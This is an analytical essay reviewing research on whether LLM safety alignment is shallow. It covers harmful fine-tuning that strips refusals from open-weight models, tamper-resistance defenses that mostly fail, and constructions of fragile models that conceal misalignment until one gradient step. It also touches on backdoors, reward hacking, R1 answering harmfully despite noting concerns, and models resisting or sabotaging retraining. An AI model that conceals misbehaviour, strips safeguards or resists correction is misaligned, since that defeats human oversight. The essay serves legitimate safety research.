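| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After mathematics tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
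| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained models as highly robust, with only a marginal increase in harmful answers after the mathematics tuning. A critic on an online forum objected that every model had returned most of the way to its original rate of harmful answers. The standard model regained 88% of that rate, the safety-pretrained model 80%, and the version with SafeBeam 72%. The critic concluded that the final differences mostly reflect lower starting points rather than greater robustness. Another member replied that the safety-pretrained models were still the safest at every stage.

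That reply is reasonable for deciding which model to release, but the critic has the better case on durability. Mathematics tuning removed most of the effect of safety tuning from all three, and the difference that remained came mainly from pretraining. Both the shallow-elicitation account and Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity roughly predict this result.

When Maini and colleagues pretrained only on the safest text, the rate of harmful answers after mathematics tuning unexpectedly rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Including rewritten harmful passages brought it down to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. A model that has never been trained on harmful material may not learn how to respond to it. The final rate was also lower when the researchers introduced the warning tags in pretraining (about 8%) rather than only in fine-tuning (about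 30%).

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues tested a stronger form of this idea. They inserted a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words in the training text, and ended the text after any "Unsafe" verdict. The model learned to check its own writing in the same way and to stop if it judged the writing unsafe. Post-training used the same format.

After fine-tuning on harmful examples, this model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests, compared with more than 75% for Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model, or more than 60% when that model used SafeBeam. But the 7% depended on the provider mixing about 30 of the original tuning examples into the customer's data and making each answer begin with a safety check. Without these measures, the rate rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics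 data.

While the provider still had control, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased safety checks that a model had learned only in post-training, while checks learned in both pretraining and post-training held up better. But someone who downloads the weights can remove the provider's help, and most of the protection then disappears. A provider that keeps adding safety examples is also partly realigning the model during the attack, so the 7% doesn't measure how well the original training lasts on its own.

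### Teaching models how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also contains stories and arguments about AI, many of which describe AI systems that deceive or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns from such text how to expect itself to behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. They then described similar situations to the models and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

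Models with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and those with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI helped less, lowering the first rate from 45% to 31% and the second from 40% to 22%. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the first rate from 45% to 51% but left the second unchanged.

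All the models then received the same post-training, which included more than 150,000 safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents still chose misaligned actions only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. The effect survived a large amount of later training, but that training did not train against it. The safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the documents and the test were about deception, power-seeking and similar risks.

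Early or extensive pretraining may not be what makes a behavior last. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, that model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents ran through all of pretraining. Both versions had lasting effects, so the documents did not need to be present throughout pretraining.

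The documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The models were also too weak to test with tools or on long tasks, so their choices between two described actions served as a proxy for their behavior.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, but no safety training.

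On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked as expected, although the differences were smaller. In chat evaluations, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually had similar scores, which were at least as high as those of the copy trained without documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents' effects therefore lasted through reinforcement learning only on tests that closely resembled the documents.

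In the chat results, stories about bad AI systems helped about as much as stories about good ones, which is especially hard to explain if the documents gave the model a good or bad character. OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. The researchers tried only one kind of document, and they acknowledge that about 340 million tokens may have been too few or come too late. Model spec midtraining did reduce harmful actions by email agents, but it used documents that explained particular values, followed by matching fine-tuning.

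### Missing knowledge and suppressed behavior

Leaving material out of pretraining has produced much stronger resistance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion weights. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on subjects unrelated to biology, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

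The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within several hundred steps.

The difference between the two kinds of safeguard was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues had compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. The Wikipedia training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, because it could disrupt whatever was suppressing the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, because they had never learned those facts and general articles could not supply them.

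For this kind of safeguard, the experiment supports step 3 of the argument, since knowledge that was only suppressed remained available. It also shows that a safeguard can last when the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a prompt supplied it, and no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker, although collecting good training data may be expensive.

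Developers probably could not protect good conduct in the same way. A model needs particular facts to answer questions about virology, and those facts come from a small part of the pretraining text, but it needs no special facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues found that models Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They therefore suspect that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not a tendency to behave in a certain way.

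Even when knowledge is removed from the training data, a model may be able to infer it from what remains. Li and colleagues built an artificial medical world in which compounds cause good or bad outcomes. They removed every text that named a compound as a way to cause harm, but kept texts that described each compound's effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of requests for ways to cause harm, apparently by reversing what it had learned about the compounds' effects. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes reduced that rate to nearly zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

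### Training against future tampering

A more direct approach is to train a model to resist later fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviews fifteen such defenses. Some are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behavior. Others let it learn but are designed to ruin its general abilities in the process, so that an attacker ends up with a useless model.

Many of the defenses rehearse an attack during training. In general form, they minimize

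L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release. L_align is low when the model is safe and useful with those weights. SimAttack briefly fine-tunes the model on harmful data D, which gives the weights θ′. The penalty R is high if the attacked model has become what the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The developer therefore looks for weights that make the model safe and useful before the simulated attack and keep it from becoming what the attacker wants afterward.

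*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, an early method of this kind. Its developers tested it against 26 attacks on a biosecurity safeguard, most of them 500 steps long, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible. But protection varied when attackers used small adapters or learning rates unlike those in the attacks simulated during training. Zloczower and colleagues cite later work in which changes as minor as a new random seed or prompt format overturned the original conclusions about TAR and another defense.

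Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest change an attacker could make, which is further training. They applied each of six defenses to four open models, then fine-tuned every defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

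Counting a defense as failed whenever harmfulness ends above its starting point is a low standard for failure, and a defense that slows an attacker may still be useful. One defense kept harmfulness low throughout in one model, Zephyr, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. But in these tests, most of the defenses only delayed the attack. The developer rehearses an attack of a fixed length and can't control what happens after that.

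Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched more widely for a successful attack. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five defended versions of Llama 3, and tested 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1.

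Ordinary post-training also had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. Hossain and colleagues found signs that it changed resistance in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that aligning a model makes its behavior either more or less durable.

### Durability without a change in behavior

The penalty R in the formula for rehearsed attacks depends on how the model would behave after an attack, with weights that no ordinary user will run. A developer could therefore, in principle, lower the penalty without changing the released model's behavior.

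For some networks this is easy to prove. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by the weights W₁ and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. Dividing the first set of weights by a number a and multiplying the second by the same number leaves the product unchanged:

(a W₂)(a⁻¹ W₁) = W₂ W₁

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) discusses rescaling a network's weights, without changing its output, as a way to make fine-tuning harder. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each multiplies its input by 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 0.01 and 100. If a training step adds 0.01 to the first weight, the original network multiplies its input by 1.01, but the rescaled one multiplies it by 2. An attacker would have to take much smaller steps in the rescaled network to avoid wrecking it.

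*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a related construction for larger networks. The construction changes selected weights to increase the curvature of the loss, which forces an attacker to train more slowly. It also adds weights that cancel the effect on the output, so the network computes the same function as before, apart from small rounding errors.

An attacker who noticed such a change might be able to reverse it, so it may not be a strong defense. As long as its weights stay the same, the altered model responds to every prompt exactly as the original does, so it is no more honest or inclined to avoid harm. The same change would make a deceptive model harder to correct.

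## Whether ease of reversal measures depth

Rescaling can make a network harder to fine-tune without changing any of its answers, so resistance to fine-tuning does not depend only on how a model behaves. But people who call alignment deep or shallow sometimes mean its resistance to fine-tuning and sometimes mean something about behavior. The argument that alignment is shallow because it is easy to remove works only if the two usually go together.

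### What "deep" can mean

A tendency might be called deep if it affects the model in many kinds of situations, or if hostile prompts can't override it. It might also be called deep if it shapes how the model works out what to do, and not only how it words the answer, or if it resists changes to the weights.

| Sense of "deep" | A typical test | Does the test change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide reach | Scores in situations unlike the training | No |
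| Resistance to prompts | Scores when a prompt pushes toward bad behavior | No |
| Role in reasoning | Whether altering an internal signal changes the model's decisions | No |
| Resistance to weight changes | Scores after further training | Yes |

The removal experiments test only resistance to weight changes. Some also found that the damage spread widely. When harmful tuning in English weakens refusals in Chinese, the two languages probably share a mechanism for refusing, but that doesn't show how far a tendency to avoid harm governed the original model's behavior. Counting refusals also doesn't measure the role of that tendency in the model's reasoning, since a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing.

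Researchers can measure how deeply a model holds a belief without changing its weights. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts in language models, either with a prompt or by fine-tuning on synthetic documents that treat the facts as true, and then measures how deeply the models believe them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to beliefs about reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. The tests check whether the model states the belief when asked, whether the belief affects loosely related tasks, whether the model keeps the belief through debate and self-criticism, and whether it judges examples of reward hacking more favorably.

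One result in *Believe It or Not* shows particularly clearly that a change can be deep and still easy to reverse. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and sort statements into true and false. After either method of implanting a false fact, the probes tended to classify the false claim as true and the correct one as false. One of the methods was prompting, which changes no weights and can be undone by deleting the prompt. Yet the prompt changed how the model represented the truth of a claim, not only the model's output.

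The probes may have detected only what the prompt treated as true, so this doesn't prove that the model held a deep belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that beliefs implanted by fine-tuning could behave much like genuine knowledge, but that those contradicting basic facts about the world remained brittle.

### The hair-trigger theorem

Bakman and colleagues prove that two models can behave identically and still differ completely in how they respond to further training. They begin with a set O of undesirable pairs (x, y), such as a request for bomb instructions and an answer that provides them. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it avoids every such pair:

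f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

Now let V be a set of training examples. One step of training on V changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the size of the step. The model is robustly aligned with respect to V if it still avoids every pair in O after this step, whatever the value of α.

By the theorem, static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment for any non-empty O and V, outside some degenerate cases. This holds even when the examples in V are entirely harmless. No test based only on a model's answers can establish that the model is robust, even with unlimited questions.

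For example, a network with two weights outputs their product, w₁w₂, when its input is 1. Rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves its output unchanged for every input.

Suppose someone trains both on a single example, in which the right answer to an input of 1 is 0. With the loss ½(w₁w₂)², the gradient is w₂ for the first weight and w₁ for the second, because w₁w₂ is 1 in both copies. To first order, a step of size η changes the product by

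Δ(w₁w₂) ≈ −η (w₁² + w₂²)

The sum in brackets is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first copy and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 for the second, so the second copy's answer changes about 50 times as much. With η = 0.01, the first copy's weights become 0.99 and 0.99, and its answer falls from 1 to about 0.98. The second copy's weights become 9.999 and 0, so its answer falls from 1 to 0.

Here the two copies learn the same lesson at different speeds. The theorem requires more, because a step on harmless data has to produce a forbidden answer to some other input x₀. This becomes possible when the network has several units between its two layers. If W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices, an invertible matrix A can mix those units without changing the output:

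(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

After one training step, the mixed network's answer to x₀ is

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄ᵀx₀) W₂SW₂ᵀ − η x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + c

Here S is AAᵀ, and x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on it. The last term, c, is proportional to η² and doesn't depend on S.

The matrix S affects the answer only after the step, so a designer can choose S freely without changing anything a tester could see beforehand. Bakman and colleagues show that the designer can make the later answer as low or as high as they like by choosing S. The answer varies continuously with S, so some choice of S produces exactly the forbidden answer.

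The proof holds only if the network makes some error on V, since otherwise the gradient is zero and nothing changes. x̄ and x₀ also must not be at right angles. The proof covers the last two layers of a simple network trained with squared loss, with the other layers frozen, though the researchers argue that the idea extends to other losses. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide in this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden units.

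The construction works for whatever step size the designer chooses, so the result doesn't depend on requiring robustness at every step size. That requirement may seem unfair, because a large enough step can ruin any model.

### One step on harmless data

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two real language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained these versions to behave well only until they were updated. They then updated each one with a single gradient step on 32 ordinary instructions, and gave the unmodified models the same step as a control. The table shows the results for Llama.

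| Llama-3.2-3B | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Recovery of facts the model should withhold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the drop in trivia scores to dishonesty, since they had trained the fragile model to give false answers after an update. The fragile Mistral model failed similarly, and its rate of safe answers fell from 94.8% to 4.4%.

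The fragile models were sensitive to the kind of data in the update. A step on another general instruction set reduced Llama's safe answers to 22.3%, but a step on school mathematics left them at 92.3%. The method also failed with a step a tenth as large. Unlike the networks in the theorem, the fragile models weren't exact copies of the originals, so a thorough enough test might have found a difference before the update.

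The theorem matters more than the experiment for the question of depth. In the theorem, the fragile network and its robust twin answer every prompt identically, so they have the same reach and the same resistance to prompts. They also process information in nearly the same way, because the mixing affects a single layer and is reversible. They differ only in how they respond to training. Resistance to weight changes therefore can't measure the other kinds of depth, although it might still be a useful sign of them.

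Bakman and colleagues describe the fragile model as concealing misalignment, which suggests that a model may never have been deeply aligned if its weights already contain a forbidden answer that appears after one step. This is reasonable for the models they built, because they put the bad behavior there. It doesn't apply to the network with weights (10, 0.1), which has no hidden second behavior and only changes faster than its twin. Reversal can be easy for either reason, and a falling refusal rate doesn't show which one applies.

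The theorem shows that such networks exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that it commonly does, though they think milder forms may arise naturally. In the experiment, the two unmodified models barely changed after one step. So ease of reversal could still be a good guide to depth among ordinary models, even if there are exceptions.

### Dispositions that would vanish when tested

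Philosophers have long debated whether a thing can have a disposition that it would never show. On a once-common view, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. C. B. Martin challenged this view in 1994 with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). A device called an electro-fink detects when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live until then, even though current wouldn't flow if a conductor touched it.

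A disposition is finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable if anything strikes it. The sorcerer has not yet done anything to the glass, so it is still exactly like the others from its production line, and Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile.

Lewis therefore proposes a different definition. A thing is disposed to give a response if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. In a language model, the property would be a feature of the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model doesn't keep the property as the definition requires, and its later behavior can't show that it lacked the disposition before.

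Some philosophers reject this treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a protected glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its protection.

Even if Lewis is right, finkish dispositions support the dispositional-change account less than they first seem to. A harmful request doesn't change a model's weights, so the model's refusals aren't finkish. Lewis's remark that "dispositions come and go" fits fine-tuning better. A glassblower can heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile, and nobody infers that the joint wasn't fragile before. But on the shallow-elicitation account, an aligned model may have been truly disposed to refuse, though not deeply. The philosophers' examples don't settle whether the disposition was deep.

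Altering a person's brain is a closer comparison. An injury or operation can make an honest person a liar, but we don't usually conclude that their honesty had been superficial. We judge it by what they did, and why, while their brain was intact.

A critic can object that training on ten examples is nothing like a brain injury, and that if someone became a liar after reading ten dishonest letters, we would think their honesty had been shallow. But a person reading a letter is more like a model reading a prompt than a model being fine-tuned. Fine-tuning calculates how to change every trainable weight to make the desired answer more likely. No surgeon can adjust a brain that precisely, and if one could, even deep honesty might not last long. This reply is weaker when fine-tuning on harmless data removes refusals, because nobody aimed that training at the refusals.

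### The case for counting durability

Ordinary ideas about character do include durability. In the *Categories*, Aristotle distinguishes settled states, such as knowledge and virtues like justice, from conditions that are "easily changed". Warmth and health are usually conditions because they soon give way to their opposites, but they can become settled if they last long enough. By this standard, a tendency to refuse that a hundred examples can remove would not be a virtue.

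Aristotle allows an exception, since a great upheaval "through disease or any such cause" can displace even knowledge. Whether easy reversal shows that a model's alignment is shallow therefore depends largely on whether fine-tuning is more like an illness or ordinary life. Ordinary life constantly changes people's brains, and someone whose honesty didn't survive a new job or new friends would not have an honest character. Most language models have had no comparable test, because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

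Aristotle's standard is therefore less suited to a model that nobody retrains, but it would apply to one that keeps learning. Bakman and colleagues point out that developers often update their models and some methods adjust a model's weights while it is in use. In such a model, a tendency that resists prompts but not weight changes might disappear through routine updates. The model's reliability would then depend partly on resistance to weight changes, whether or not we call that resistance depth.

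Alignment could also be shallow for reasons unrelated to how easily it can be undone. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) calls it shallow for two reasons. Training on human preferences leaves unwanted abilities in place, so a few examples can recover them. More importantly, in Millière's view, this training reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of prompt and doesn't teach a model to deliberate when its norms conflict.

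Millière compares models with an employee who gets an urgent request from a supposed colleague for access to a sensitive system. The employee may feel obliged both to help and to follow security rules. People sometimes give in, especially when they are hurried or tired, but they can also stop and weigh the two obligations. According to Millière, an ordinary language model has no process for weighing them, and its response depends on which trained tendency the request's wording activates more strongly.

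Millière found that DeepSeek's R1 could note a safety concern in its written reasoning and then give a harmful answer anyway, so writing out reasoning does not by itself answer this objection. On this view, real deliberation requires noticing a conflict between norms, judging how much each norm matters in the situation, resolving the conflict on principle and then acting on that reasoning. R1 often failed to act on its reasoning.

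This is better evidence of shallowness than any removal experiment, because Millière tested whether the model's reasoning guided its conduct without changing its weights. The evidence comes from models of early 2025, however. Millière holds that preference training generalizes only to prompts similar to the training prompts. Lindsey's later judgment partly supports this, but Claude's training on ethical advice carried over to very different situations.

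Another argument rests on the hypothesis that a model's values come mainly from whichever training gives it its abilities. In an online discussion, one writer ranked kinds of moral training from deep to shallow, with raising a child in a set of values for years near the deep end and making a student write "I won't do X" a hundred times at the shallow end. The writer placed current alignment training closest to a high-school ethics class, because most of a model's training has nothing to do with ethics.

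Others in the discussion objected that narrow training can affect a model broadly, as emergent misalignment shows. One suggested that writing "I won't do X" may fail because it is so unlike acting in real life, whereas developers can more easily train models in conditions that resemble real use. OpenAI's trait training is also a poor fit for the comparison with an ethics class, since a small share of special conversations improved behavior widely. Still, the comparison gives a reason to expect training to have shallow effects, and that reason doesn't depend on how easily the effects can be removed.

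### How far easy removal should change a belief

The disagreement about durability is partly about words, but its effect on the argument can be put in numbers. Suppose someone starts out thinking the shallow and deep accounts equally likely, then learns that a few examples can remove a model's refusals. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the shallow account:

P(shallow | easy removal) = P(easy removal | shallow) / [P(easy removal | shallow) + P(easy removal | deep)]

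This short form holds only when the starting odds are even. If we also assume that easy removal has a probability of 0.95 when alignment is shallow, the result depends on how likely easy removal would be if alignment were deep.

| P(easy removal, if shallow) | P(easy removal, if deep) | Probability that alignment is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 53% |

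These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities. Two people can accept every result of the removal experiments and still disagree about whether alignment is shallow. The results should barely change the mind of someone who thinks fine-tuning can overwrite almost anything, but they should make someone who expects deep tendencies to resist fine-tuning fairly confident that alignment is shallow.

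Some evidence favors a figure nearer 0.7 than 0.2. Emergent misalignment was broad, yet after training on a few hundred good examples, most of it no longer appeared in ordinary tests. In the password-locked models, even the suppression of a real ability was often easy to reverse. But OpenAI's trait-trained model kept most of its good behavior outside medicine after harmful medical training, which suggests at least some broad tendencies last.

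The 0.95 figure may also be too high. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were narrow rules that survived safety training, so a behavior can be shallow and still hard to remove. If we lower the figure to 0.8, as in the last row of the table, the evidence carries almost no weight.

Updating again for every new removal study would also be a mistake, because the studies aren't independent. They mostly repeat one finding, that fine-tuning can remove refusals, and if a deep disposition would be easy to remove in one experiment, it would probably be easy to remove in the next. Treating ten such studies as independent, with likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.7, would overstate the evidence by raising the probability of shallowness to about 95%.

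A different kind of observation could add more evidence. Suppose a model loses its refusals after harmless training with probability 0.6 if its alignment is shallow and 0.3 if it is deep. Observing this loss would raise the probability of shallow alignment from 58% to about 73% if the two observations were independent. The true increase is probably smaller, because a model whose weights are generally sensitive to training would lose its refusals in both experiments.

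Researchers could estimate the missing probability by experiment. They could use similar amounts of data to train tendencies that differ in how widely they apply and in their role in the model's reasoning, and measure these differences without changing the weights. They could then count how many examples it takes to remove each tendency. If the widely applied ones took many more examples, easy removal would be good evidence of shallowness. The tests of belief depth are a starting point because they already grade implanted beliefs in several ways before any further training.

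### Lasting values and correctable ones

Some people argue that easy removal isn't entirely a fault, because values that are hard to remove are also hard to correct. Present methods don't guarantee that a model learns the values its developers intended, and a lasting mistake could be worse than the loss of a good value.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes Claude's good conduct will come mainly from its character and judgment, with a few absolute rules as a backstop. But it also wants Claude to avoid undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it, and to put this above its other ethical aims for now, because current models may behave harmfully as a result of mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

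Anthropic accepts the drawback that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else from carrying out a more dangerous bioweapons attack. The company prefers predictable behavior to leaving such exceptions to the model's judgment.

Anthropic does want one disposition to be very firm, writing that Claude's disposition to be safe in this sense "must be robust to ethical mistakes, flaws in its values" and attempts to argue it out of good behavior. A model with this disposition would accept correction even when it was confident that its other values were right. A model's values could then be both lasting and correctable, as long as accepting correction is among the values that last.

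This firmness concerns what the model does while its weights stay fixed, and doesn't require the weights to resist training. A model might never act against its overseers and still be very hard to retrain because training changes its behavior only slowly. Another might be easy to retrain but inclined to sabotage the process if it could. Anthropic asks for depth in the sense of reach and resistance to prompts, which fits well with weights that the developer can easily change.

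If a developer can easily change a model's alignment to correct a mistake, an attacker can easily remove it too. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can partly prevent such attacks while still making its own corrections, since it controls who may fine-tune the model and with what data. Once the weights are public, anyone can change them. Tamper-resistant training has mostly delayed attackers rather than stopped them, and it would also hinder a developer who later found a mistake.

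The practical reply therefore gives developers a reason not to make every trained value as hard to remove as possible, especially while they are unsure which values they have trained, but it doesn't show that current alignment is deep. If a model turned out not to accept correction, or to have learned a distorted version of that value, retraining its weights might be the only way left to fix the problem.
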